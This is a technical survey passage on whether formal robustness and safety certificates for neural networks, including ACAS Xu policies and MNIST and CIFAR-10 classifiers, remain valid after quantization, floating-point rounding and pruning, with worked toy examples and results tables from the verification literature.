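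If a certificate fails because rounding moves the outputs too far, networks with larger quantization errors should be less robust. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) compared quantization error with robustness, using three sizes of neighbourhood around each of 30 MNIST images. They proved limits on how far a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a network could differ from the original, then checked whether each version was robust. As the neighbourhoods grew, the 8-bit version had small errors and stayed robust, while the 4-bit version had larger errors, and both its errors and its failures increased.

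The paper only "speculate[s]" that the two are correlated, and this caution is justified. The experiments cover a single network at two bit widths, and a larger neighbourhood leaves more room for both a large error and a counterexample, so the two would tend to rise together even if neither caused the other. Still, the transfer rule gives a reason to expect a link, because a certificate can fail only where the error is at least as large as the margin. The paper suggests using the proved error to guide the choice of how many bits to keep.

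For control policies, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such limits for ten of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. It does not prove the safety properties again for the quantized networks, so its figures show how much margin a certificate would need rather than how many certificates survive.

They considered inputs within a given distance of one chosen encounter, measured on the networks' scaled inputs. Within a distance of 0.023, their main method confined the change in a score to an interval with an average width of 5.1 at both 6 and 8 bits, and 3.7 at 10 bits. An interval 5.1 wide means that τ is at least 2.55, so under the transfer rule a certificate about which advisory wins would need a margin above 5.1.

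Within a distance of 0.102, the new method's average width was 706, and an older method still gave 435. Nearly all of the width must come from looseness in the calculation, not from quantization changing the scores by hundreds. At a distance of 0.074, the new method's widths varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although rounding becomes much finer over that range. A certificate could well survive in such a region, but these bounds can't prove it.

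### Training a network that can be certified after quantization

An engineer can train the quantized network to be easy to certify, rather than rely on a certificate surviving quantization. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) does this by running the interval calculation from the first section during training. At each step, the program rounds the weights and passes a whole neighbourhood of a training image through the network as intervals, with the same rounding and clamping that the chip will apply. The network is robust in that neighbourhood if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, and training penalizes any overlap.

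The 4-bit toy policy shows how this differs from ordinary training with rounding. Ordinary training could bring the throttle within its limit of 0.7 by lowering the first output weight from 3/4 to 2/4. The property would then be true, but a single interval pass couldn't prove it. The first neuron can reach 4/4 and the second 2/4, so the pass gives an upper bound of 2/4 × 4/4 + 2/4 × 2/4 = 12/16, or 0.75, which is above the limit.

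Interval training would also penalize that bound, and could lower the second weight to 1 quarter. The bound would then be 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10 sixteenths, which the chip rounds down to 0.5, and one pass would prove the property. This change would make the policy easier to verify, but it would also alter what the policy does, lowering the throttle at x = 0 from 0.25 to 0.

Rounding makes training difficult because training depends on slopes, and a rounded quantity has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Lechner and colleagues use a common workaround. They round when computing the outputs, but treat the rounding as if it had a slope of 1 when computing how to adjust the weights. They also start with single images and gradually widen the neighbourhoods to 4 grey levels.

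The table compares their 8-bit networks with the earlier results of Henzinger and colleagues. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The last two columns give the certified accuracy when each pixel can change by up to 1 or 4 levels.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Certified, 1 level | Certified, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
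| MNIST, earlier method | 97.1% | 99% (of a subset) | 53% |
| MNIST, interval training | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, earlier method | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST, interval training | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, interval training, strong limit on weights | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, interval training, weak limit on weights | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The improvement on the first two datasets is large, but the results are not directly comparable. The earlier method ran on smaller networks, and a low figure for it can mean that the solver ran out of time rather than that the network was attackable. Still, the training itself clearly helped. For changes of up to 4 levels on MNIST, one interval pass and a search for attacks left only 3.51% of images undecided, and splitting the neighbourhoods into smaller pieces barely reduced this, to 3.47%.

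On CIFAR-10 the method fails. Lechner and colleagues could train either a fairly accurate network with no certified images, or one that was certified on most of the images it classified correctly but misclassified 70% of all images. They traced the problem to clamping, which replaces any value above the 8-bit maximum with that maximum. The wide intervals used in training exceed the maximum even where the ordinary values don't. Above the maximum the slope is zero, so training gets no signal about how to improve. They suggest letting the range of representable values adapt to the intervals.

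A certificate obtained in this way applies to only one quantized network. If the engineer later moves from 8 bits to 6, the certificate doesn't automatically carry over. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) tries to avoid tying training to one quantization scheme. Its method, CACTUS, looks for weights that can shift a little without much effect on the training loss, whatever the pattern of quantization. That should make the network more tolerant of later rounding. However, a small average effect on the training data doesn't prove that a property holds for every input in a region, so each quantized version would still need its own certificate.

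Certificates that rely on sampling also need adapting. Randomized smoothing computes its certified radius from the exact distribution of the noise it adds, which is normally continuous. An integer-only chip can't produce continuous noise, and rounding the noise changes its distribution in a way that is hard to account for. Lin and colleagues therefore used discrete noise and proved a new guarantee for it. Their 8-bit networks had certified accuracy close to that of full-precision smoothing on CIFAR-10 and on a set of larger photographs, with a mild loss in a few cases.

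Voting over 100,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence still took the integer version 55.8 seconds per image on a desktop processor, compared with 194.4 seconds for the floating-point version. A policy that has to act within half a second could use only about 900 copies on that machine. Under the standard formula for continuous noise, the largest certifiable radius would then fall from about 3.8 times the noise level to about 2.4 times, even if every copy gave the same answer.

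## Can a verifier model the arithmetic the device really uses?

The certificates that Giacobbe and colleagues counted were proofs about a network computed in exact real numbers. A processor running the original 32-bit network rounds after almost every operation, and it may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. So even before quantization, the network's behavior on the device can differ from what was proved.

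### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. It can store 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217, because just above 2²⁴ only even numbers fit. The result of adding three numbers can then depend on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the device rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 binary digits, so 64-bit arithmetic gets this sum right in either order, but it fails in the same way at 2⁵³.

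A neuron adds up one product for each input. Graphics processors split this sum among many units working in parallel, and the order in which they combine the partial results can vary. Most neurons in an ACAS Xu network have fifty inputs, and there are about 10⁷⁶ ways to add fifty numbers two at a time.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these effects can make a certificate false. They checked image classifiers trained to be robust with a complete verifier that ignored the network's rounding. They then ran the classifiers with five standard implementations of the same type of layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. For each implementation, they found certified images that the running network classified differently after a permitted change. Because the implementations round differently, they had to find separate counterexamples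 for each. Other researchers had already seen Reluplex give occasional wrong answers on large benchmarks, which fits its developers' warning about floating point.

Some verifiers try to account for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the final interval always contains the exact real-number output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this does not make them sound for the deployed network. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, computed in 32-bit floating point, shows why. A verifier that cancels the two large terms first gets the interval [1, 1], a correct bound on the true sum. A device that works from left to right outputs 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier followed the device's order, it would place 16,777,216 + 1 in [16,777,216, 16,777,218] and the final result in [0, 2], which contains both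 answers.

Interval bounds contain the device's result if the verifier computes them using the orders of arithmetic operations that give the smallest and largest values. But a device whose order varies can produce different outputs for the same input, and the property must hold for all of them. Szász and colleagues argue that proving this is computationally much harder than bounding the ideal network. They also tested well-known verifiers and found that every one could certify a network that behaved quite differently once deployed, if someone had tailored the network to the device.

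The danger at 32 bits is small for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions on three image classifiers. A search found false certificates for all three, but only for input changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. For the sizes normally certified on these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, the search refuted no certificate for a test image. Murray then altered the weights so that the real-number certificates stayed the same and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three classifiers, up to 7.9% of those issued. The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it doesn't account for rounding.

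Using fewer bits per number makes the problem worse, even without tampering. With 16-bit floating point, the search found false certificates for changes of 0.0004 to 0.009, which are several thousand times larger than the changes found at 32 bits.

### What it costs to include the rounding

Rounding enters in two places, the verifier's own calculations and the network's. Exact fractions take care of the verifier. To cover the network as well, Murray extends the Lipschitz certificate. The ordinary version checks that the chosen class's lead at an input x exceeds L · ε, where ε is the size of the allowed change and L limits how fast the lead can shrink. The extended version requires

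lead computed by the device − E₁ − L · ε − E₂ > 0

E₁ limits how far rounding can have moved the lead at x, and E₂ does the same for every other input in the region. The certificate needs both because the Lipschitz limit holds only in real arithmetic. Subtracting E₁ from the device's lead at x gives a lower bound on the real-number lead there. Subtracting L · ε then bounds the real-number lead at the changed input, and subtracting E₂ bounds the device's lead at that input. With a device lead of 1.0, L · ε = 0.7 and E₁ = E₂ = 0.1, the result is 0.1 and the certificate holds. If E₁ and E₂ are each 0.2, the result is −0.1 and the check fails.

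This is the transfer rule again, with the ideal network as the original and the same network on the device as the derived one. Adding up errors layer by layer gave useless bounds for coarse rounding, but it can work here because one 32-bit rounding changes a number by at most one part in 16.8 million. The error limit covers fully connected networks with ReLU or similarly simple activation functions. It holds for any order of addition, which answers the objection of Szász and colleagues for those networks, but the computer-checked version of the proof assumes one particular order.

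Some inputs lose their certificates as a result. The table shows certified accuracy on six tasks, including EMNIST (handwritten characters) and HIGGS (particle physics). For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured differences to replace some worst-case assumptions.

| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
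| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| HIGGS | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while the 62-class EMNIST network loses less than one percentage point. The two have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, and a CIFAR-10 colour image has 3,072 of them. As a vector, a CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the allowed change, compared with 35 times for EMNIST.

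Checking an input takes a few milliseconds. ERAN was the only other public verifier Murray knew of that accounts for floating-point rounding on networks of this size, and its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of five classifiers. At 16 bits neither tool certified anything, so neither helps an engineer who compresses a network only by converting its 32-bit floating-point numbers to 16-bit.

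Many complete verifiers instead solve a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The usual solvers work in floating point, so rounding can cause errors in the proof as well as in the network's output. Jia and Rinard mention solvers extended to give exact or safely rounded answers, but in 2020 these were slow and nobody had applied them to neural networks. Even with a sound solver, the inequalities would still have to describe the device's rounding. Otherwise, the proof would apply only to a network computed in exact real arithmetic.

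Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of this. A fixed-point number is stored as an integer, such as a count of quarters, so a device can add fixed-point numbers exactly in any order if the register holding the sum is wide enough. According to Henzinger and colleagues, adding n products of k-bit integers takes up to 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits. With 8-bit numbers and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the sum needs at most 27 bits, and chips normally use 32. All the rounding then happens at known places and by a limited amount, which is why Szász and colleagues name fixed-point arithmetic as a route to proofs that hold on the device. Quantizing a network to integers still invalidates any proof made before quantization.

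One way to use a model of the device's arithmetic is to prove a limit on the total rounding error and require the certificate's margin to exceed it. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) describes work from 2023 that selects a bit width for each layer and proves such a limit. The engineer must fix the bit widths, the kinds of input and the required accuracy in advance, but a device in the field may meet changing conditions.

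Kushner and colleagues propose changing the device instead, so that it uses the arithmetic assumed in the proof. Their method computes the most significant digits of a result first and stops once there are enough for the network's next step. A ReLU, for example, needs only the sign to decide whether to output zero. The leading digits are enough to show that 5.3128 − 2.9071 is positive, but 2.9071 − 2.9070 requires all of them. On one example network, the first block of digits settled 92.3% of 8.9 million comparisons. The worst case took 1,151 blocks because the two quantities being compared were exactly equal.

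This method adds significant overhead in software, so Kushner and colleagues want to build it into a systolic array, a grid of simple processors that pass results to their neighbours. The hardware is unfinished. They also plan to triplicate parts of the calculation, because radiation or an attacker can flip bits in a chip's memory. If that changes the network the chip computes, a proof about the original network no longer applies.

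### Writing a quantized network as a formula

Since integer arithmetic is predictable, a verifier can also skip the error limits and describe every step of a quantized network exactly. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for their counts of lost certificates, and Henzinger and colleagues made the method faster. For each neuron, the verifier writes down the sum, the rounding and the clamping as the chip performs them. Like Reluplex, it then adds the input region and the opposite of the property. For the 4-bit toy policy and the property that the throttle never exceeds 0.7, the formula is:

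0 ≤ q ≤ 4
h₁ = (5q − 3) / 4, rounded down and clamped to 0…7
h₂ = (−4q + 8) / 4, rounded down and clamped to 0…7
y = (3h₁ + 2h₂) / 4, rounded down
y ≥ 3

Here q is the input and y the output, both counted in quarters. The last line constrains the throttle to at least 0.75, the lowest value on this chip that breaks the limit. A solver finds q = 4 and y = 3, which is the counterexample at x = 1.

With the first output weight lowered from 3 to 2, y is at most 2 for all five inputs. The formula therefore has no solution, which proves the property. A single interval pass could not prove it because, unlike the exact formula, it does not represent that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same q.

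An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for a solution, using bit-vectors, which are strings of bits of fixed length. If quick searches fail, it replaces each number with its separate bits and each addition or multiplication with the logic gates that would compute it. It then looks for a combination of zeros and ones that satisfies the whole formula. An MNIST network with 64 neurons in its first hidden layer performs 50,176 multiplications in that layer alone, so the formula becomes very large.

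Ordinary verifiers split the problem into cases by fixing each ReLU as on or off, which leaves a linear problem they can solve quickly. Rounding also undermines this approach, because a rounded and clamped ReLU is a staircase with up to 256 steps at 8 bits instead of two straight lines.

Henzinger and colleagues found three ways to shrink the formula. They first run an interval pass to find the range of each neuron. In the toy policy, (5q − 3) / 4 never exceeds 4.25, so the upper clamp at 7 never acts and the verifier can delete it. The verifier also uses these ranges to work out how many bits each sum needs. The sum 5q − 3 lies between −3 and 17, which fits in 6 bits, while the general formula above would reserve 9. Finally, the verifier reuses multiplications, so once it has 3x, it gets 6x by shifting the bits one place left.

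They tested this on a 6-bit MNIST classifier, with about a hundred images for each size of change. With all three shortcuts, the solver settled 318 of 391 queries. Without the simplified clamps, it settled only 88. Leaving out either the bit-saving or the reuse of multiplications reduced the total by two or three. The median time for a settled query fell from 2,798 seconds with the earlier encoding to 5 seconds, even though the new set of settled queries included many harder ones.

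### Integer programming

QVIP, the verifier by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the bits with linear inequalities over whole numbers, which form an integer linear program. The difficulty is to express a staircase with straight lines. QVIP gives each step of the staircase its own switch, a variable that is either 0 or 1. For the first neuron of the toy policy, with z = (5q − 3) / 4 and M standing for a very large number, the constraints are:

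v₀ + v₁ + … + v₇ = 1
h₁ = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 7·v₇
z < 1·v₀ + 2·v₁ + … + 7·v₆ + M·v₇
z ≥ −M·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 7·v₇

The first line turns on exactly one switch, and the second makes the output equal to that step's height. The last two lines allow a switch to be on only if z lies on its step. At q = 4, z is 4.25, which is at least 4 and below 5, so only v₄ can be on and h₁ is 4. (Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, so their steps begin and end at halves.) An interval pass again lets the verifier drop switches that can't be on, here v₅, v₆ and v₇, because z never exceeds 4.25.

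The table compares the share of queries about the 6-bit classifier that each method settled. The first two columns of results come from Henzinger and colleagues and the last from Zhang and colleagues, who allowed two hours per query on a different machine.

| Allowed change in grey levels | Earlier bit-vector encoding | With the three shortcuts | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
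| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues also ran the improved bit-vector method on their own machine. At a change of 4 levels, the method took 4,800 seconds in total on the queries it could settle. QVIP settled the same queries in under 11 seconds on a single thread.

Henzinger and colleagues give this classifier two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, while Zhang and colleagues list only the layer of 64. The difference matters because a second layer makes the problem much harder. Zhang and colleagues trained their own 6-bit network with layers of 64 and 32, and QVIP settled only 24.5% of queries on it at a change of 4 levels, even with 28 threads.

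More bits did not make verification slower in these tests. With the same network shape and allowed change, QVIP settled every query at 8 and 10 bits, in less than a second on average. At 4 bits it settled 44.9% of queries, and those took almost six minutes each. A likely reason is that the networks with more bits were also more robust, so a change of 4 levels was probably well below the sizes at which queries become hard.

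An exact encoding is only useful if it describes the quantization that the device performs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, point out that earlier verifiers modelled a simplified scheme, while PyTorch, a widely used framework, converts a real number r to an integer q by

q = round(r / s + z)

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents zero. With s = 0.1 and z = 128, the value 0.32 becomes 131, which represents 0.3. Scales and zero points can differ between neurons, and every layer has to convert between them. A proof for a scheme that simplifies this arithmetic therefore applies to a different network from the one PyTorch produces.

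Their verifier, EQV, encodes this scheme exactly and with fewer variables. It uses one whole-number variable for the rounded value and two inequalities that keep it within half a unit of the sum, instead of a switch for every step. Before solving the full integer program, which takes more compute, it follows gradients to search for a counterexample and computes bounds that may prove the property or at least simplify the program.

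In a rough comparison on networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, QVIP exceeded the 300-second limit on 30 of 100 images at a change of 4 levels. The new integer program finished all of them, even without the methods that take less computation. Huang and colleagues offer this comparison only for reference because the two tools need differently quantized networks.

The following table shows how many of 100 MNIST images EQV left undecided after 30 minutes each.

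| Hidden layers | Undecided at 4 levels | Undecided at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 neurons | 0% | 0% |
| Two of 100 | 3% | 16% |
| Three of 100 | 4% | 49% |
| Two of 256 | 8% | 51% |
| Two of 512 | 11% | 82% |

The largest of these networks was about twice the size of any that earlier tools for quantized networks had handled. Running the integer program and the bound calculation on 20 threads improved the results by less than 10%.

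Both integer-programming tools encode the network exactly, but they solve the resulting program with Gurobi, a commercial solver that, as Jia and Rinard note, computes in 64-bit floating point, so rounding errors can still affect their results. A bit-vector solver works on individual bits and adds no rounding of its own. It is slower, but it gives the stronger proof unless someone checks the integer solver's answer by other means.

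### Is the problem harder after quantization?

Huang and colleagues found that more queries stayed undecided for their quantized networks than for the originals, and suggested that quantized networks may be harder to verify. Complexity theory can help us determine whether this is unavoidable. A problem is in the class NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, even when finding one is hard. Finding a counterexample is in NP because we can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. For ReLU networks in real arithmetic, the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

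Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Those problems include all of NP and, most researchers believe, much harder ones. A standard example is deciding whether a statement such as "for every a there is a b such that …" is true, when each letter stands for 0 or 1 and "for every" and "there is" may alternate many times.

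The proof turns any such statement into a question about a quantized network. One example is the statement "for every a there is a b that differs from a". Since a can be 0 or 1, we write it as the two-bit string 01, with one bit for each case. The network's input supplies b as another two-bit string, giving its value in each case. If b is 10, the strings differ in every position, so the statement is true.

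Swapping the order gives "there is a b that differs from every a". This b must have the same value in both cases, so it is either 00 or 11. Each of these agrees with 01 in one position, so the statement is false. In the proof, the network restricts which cases a letter may depend on, and the property checks all positions at once.

With k "for every" letters there are 2ᵏ cases, so each string needs 2ᵏ bits. Thirty such letters require strings more than a billion bits long. The description of the problem is still short because the bit width is written in decimal, and 1,073,741,824 has only ten digits.

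Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the extra hardness comes from the quantized network, since checking the property on its own is in NP. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer disagree in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026). They split the problem into cases by how it specifies the arithmetic and the property. A linear property compares weighted sums of inputs or outputs, as in "the throttle never exceeds 0.7". A bit-vector property can also apply logical operations to the individual bits of a number.

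| What the verifier receives | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| A network in exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Not considered |
| A network already stored at the device's bit width | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An exact network and a separate bit width, in fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, in floating point with an exponent of fixed length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
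| The same, in any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

The second row is the usual situation for a deployed network. If every weight is stored with 8 bits, an input also consists of 8-bit numbers, so a counterexample is no longer than the description of the network. Running the network on a proposed counterexample and checking the property takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP whichever kind of property we use.

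The argument fails when the bit width is given separately, as a number that the verifier must apply to an exact network. A counterexample might then contain a billion bits even though the whole problem fits on a page, and writing it down could take exponentially long. For linear properties, Alsmann and colleagues argue that if any counterexample exists, one with a short description does too, so the length is not a problem. But bit-vector properties can make every one of the billion bits matter, as in the proof by Henzinger and colleagues.

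In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues say that the richer language for properties, not quantization, causes the jump to PSPACE. Their theorems show that this explanation is incomplete, because the jump requires both bit-vector properties and a separate bit width. With bit-vector properties, the problem stays in NP if the network is already stored at its bit width. With a separate bit width, it stays in NP if the properties are linear.

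Real devices don't meet both conditions. Their numbers have perhaps 4 to 32 bits, and linear inequalities can express the usual safety properties, which limit an output or compare scores. So quantization doesn't move the practical problem into a harder class, and the PSPACE result can't explain why tools for quantized networks have lagged behind. The staircases and the smaller amount of work on these tools are more likely causes. But NP-completeness only describes how the worst case grows, so a verifier for quantized networks can still be thousands of times slower than one for real-valued networks, even though both problems are in the same class.

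For some control policies, a much simpler exact method is to run the quantized network on every input it can receive. The toy policy has only five possible inputs. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers. At 8 bits each, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, which a program running a million per second would finish in 13 days. At 16 bits each, there would be about 10²⁴, far too many to try. An MNIST image whose pixels can each move by a single grey level has about 10³⁷⁴ possible versions.

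## Does a certificate survive pruning?

If pruning removes only parts that never affected the output on the certificate's region, the pruned network computes the same function there and the certificate still holds. But most pruning removes weights that merely look unimportant, which changes the function, so the old proof no longer applies. The pruned network may, however, be easier to certify than the original.

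### Removing neurons that provably do nothing

The toy policy computes y = 0.65h₁ + 0.4h₂, with h₁ = max(0, 1.2x − 0.2) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x). Suppose the car uses this policy only when the gap x is between 0.5 and 1. There, 0.5 − x is never positive, so the second neuron always outputs 0 and we can delete it. The input to the first neuron's ReLU is at least 0.4, so the ReLU never changes anything and we can replace h₁ with 1.2x − 0.2. The whole network shrinks to a line:

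y = 0.65(1.2x − 0.2) = 0.78x − 0.13

On this region the line gives exactly the same outputs as the original, such as 0.26 at x = 0.5 and 0.65 at x = 1. Any property proved for the original there also holds for the line, including monotonicity, which cannot be transferred by a positive bound on the difference between outputs. Nothing is guaranteed outside the region. At x = 0 the line gives −0.13 instead of 0.2, and it falls below the lower limit of 0.1 for every x below about 0.295.

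In larger networks, a verifier can find such neurons. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) looked for neurons that always output zero in the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They ran each network on 20,000 random inputs and ruled out every neuron that was active on any of them, which left 1,069 candidates out of 13,500. They then used a verifier to check whether any input could activate each candidate. The verifier proved that 535 were never active and found an activating input for 15. It reached its four-hour limit on the other 519.

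They could therefore remove 4% of the neurons, and about 10% in the most redundant network. Ranking weights by size would miss some of these neurons, because a neuron that subtracts two equal quantities always outputs zero, however large its weights are.

The proofs have a small gap. The verifier could not express "not zero", so it checked whether a neuron's output could reach 0.01. A removed neuron might therefore still output a smaller nonzero value. Changing the threshold had almost no effect on which neurons were removed.

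*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) also removes neurons that are always active, like the first neuron in the toy example. Such a neuron computes a plain weighted sum, so its weights can be multiplied into the next layer, as with 0.65 × 1.2 above. The result is exact in real arithmetic, but a device must round the new weights, so the caveats about rounding apply again.

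Over the whole input range of the ACAS Xu networks, this raised the share of removable neurons only from 4% to 4.2%. But Lahav and Katz also cut the input space into 32,768 boxes and examined 50 of them closely. On average they could remove 82.5% of the neurons for a box, and for some boxes all of them, leaving a linear function. Each box needs its own network, however. If the sample is typical, the full set would contain about 5,700 times as many neurons as the original, so the method speeds up each run but uses much more memory.

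Some of those removals preserve the winning class but not the scores. In one of their examples, a network scores two classes at 1.3 and 0.3 before a removal and at 1.0 and 0.6 after it. A certificate that the first class wins still holds, but a certificate that it leads by at least 0.5 fails because the lead falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

Lahav and Katz also replaced neurons that can be either on or off with a straight line, and bounded the error. If the input to a ReLU lies between −l and u, with l and u both positive, the best line is wrong by at most

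l · u / (2(l + u))

For the second toy neuron, l and u are both 0.5 over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the error is at most 0.125. The output weight of 0.4 reduces this bound to 0.05. The upper limit on the throttle has a margin of exactly 0.05, so it survives by the transfer rule. The lower limit has a margin of only 0.033, so it would need a new proof.

These errors add up quickly in a real network. Allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised the share of neurons removed from the ACAS Xu networks to 4.6%, with a proved bound of 2.64 on the output error. Allowing 0.01 raised the share to 4.9%, but the bound rose to 525, which is too large to transfer a certificate. Lahav and Katz say their bounds are far from tight.

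Exact removal works better when the network is trained with a penalty on the size of its weights. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers this way, with the penalty set low enough not to reduce accuracy. They could then remove up to 56% of the connections on CIFAR-10 without changing the network's output on the chosen inputs. Their method finds all the neurons that are always on or always off by solving a single optimization problem, and was typically 183 times faster than the previous best method.

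### Removing weights that look unimportant

Engineers more often remove the lowest-ranked weights and retrain the network. According to *SimCert* (2026), they mostly judge the result by testing. Accuracy may recover fully, but the old proof consists of bounds on neurons with specific weights, and pruning and retraining change those weights.

When we pruned the weight 0.4 from the toy policy, the lower limit failed. Retraining can repair this. Suppose we adjust the remaining output weight and add a constant, so that the pruned policy fits the original's outputs at the same five points as before:

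y = 0.474h₁ + 0.138

Both limits hold again, but we need a new proof because the old one bounded 0.65h₁ + 0.4h₂. Since h₁ lies in [0, 1], a single interval pass now puts the throttle in [0.138, 0.612]. For the original policy, we had to split the region into two pieces to prove the upper limit and four to prove the lower one.

### Why a pruned network can be easier to certify

A complete verifier needs to split cases only for neurons whose bounds allow the ReLU's input to be either positive or negative. Until it splits such a neuron, it usually replaces the ReLU with a linear approximation, which loosens later bounds. Pruning the neuron avoids both the split and the looser bounds.

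Removing single weights can also help. In an interval pass, the width of a neuron's range before the ReLU is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Setting a weight to zero drops a term from this sum. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) extends the argument to whole networks and concludes that pruning never widens any interval.

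That conclusion is too strong, because the argument assumes that the narrower interval lies inside the old one. Take a neuron that computes max(0, a − 3b), with a between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2. The sum lies between −6 and −2, so the neuron always outputs 0. Pruning the weight on b narrows the interval before the ReLU to between 0 and 1, but the neuron can now output anything in that range, so the interval after the ReLU is wider than before.

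Retraining can also undo the benefit of pruning. The theorem in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* covers only the pruning step, and the paper notes that further training can enlarge the remaining weights and worsen the robustness bound. It therefore predicts that a policy's robustness will rise unevenly as pruning and training alternate.

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much pruning helps verifiers. They trained two small classifiers on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, pruned them in different ways, and retrained them. They then gave three verifiers ten minutes per query to decide whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could change the predicted class. The table totals the results for the unpruned and most heavily pruned networks.

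| Networks | Queries decided, of 236 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 2 | 98.2–98.5% | 89.4–89.5% |
| 90% of weights removed | 62 | 98.2–98.5% | 88.7–89.5% |
| 75–80% of neurons removed | 201 | 95.1–96.3% | 85.4–87.1% |

Removing neurons helped more than removing weights, even though it left more weights in place. This is probably because a complete verifier's work depends mainly on the number of ReLUs, and a neuron that loses most of its weights still has one.

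These counts are not certified accuracy, because a query also counts as decided when the verifier finds a counterexample. On one MNIST network, removing neurons made verification much easier but reduced the share of test images on which the network withstood a simple attack from 32.2% to 17.0%.

After heavy pruning, one verifier sometimes reported immediately that no counterexample existed, and another returned values that were not numbers. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability and counted these queries as timeouts. An engineer who accepted such an answer could get a false certificate for the pruned network.

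### Certified accuracy before and after

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, measured certified accuracy itself. They trained image classifiers using either adversarial training, on images altered by an attack, or certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds, like the interval training described earlier. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights (or a similar share of whole channels), reset the rest to their values before training, and trained again. A complete verifier checked the first 200 test images, spending up to five minutes on each.

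In networks given certified training on CIFAR-10, pruning raised certified accuracy from 43.0% to 51.2% and ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 62.2%. The best result came from adding a training penalty on neurons with undecided signs. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of pruning, because the paper verifies every pruned version on 200 images and reports the best result on those same images.

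*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) targets undecided neurons directly. The method finds neurons in an adversarially trained network that are undecided on many images but contribute little to the output. It replaces the ReLU in each of these neurons with a line, ax + b, and trains a and b along with the rest of the network. Pruning a neuron is the special case in which a and b are both zero.

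Lahav and Katz also replaced ReLUs with lines, but they chose each line to minimize its error and added up the errors to bound the total. In grafting, the lines are learned in training and there is no such bound, so the original network's certificate doesn't carry over. Grafting also doesn't necessarily save memory, since its purpose is to make verification easier.

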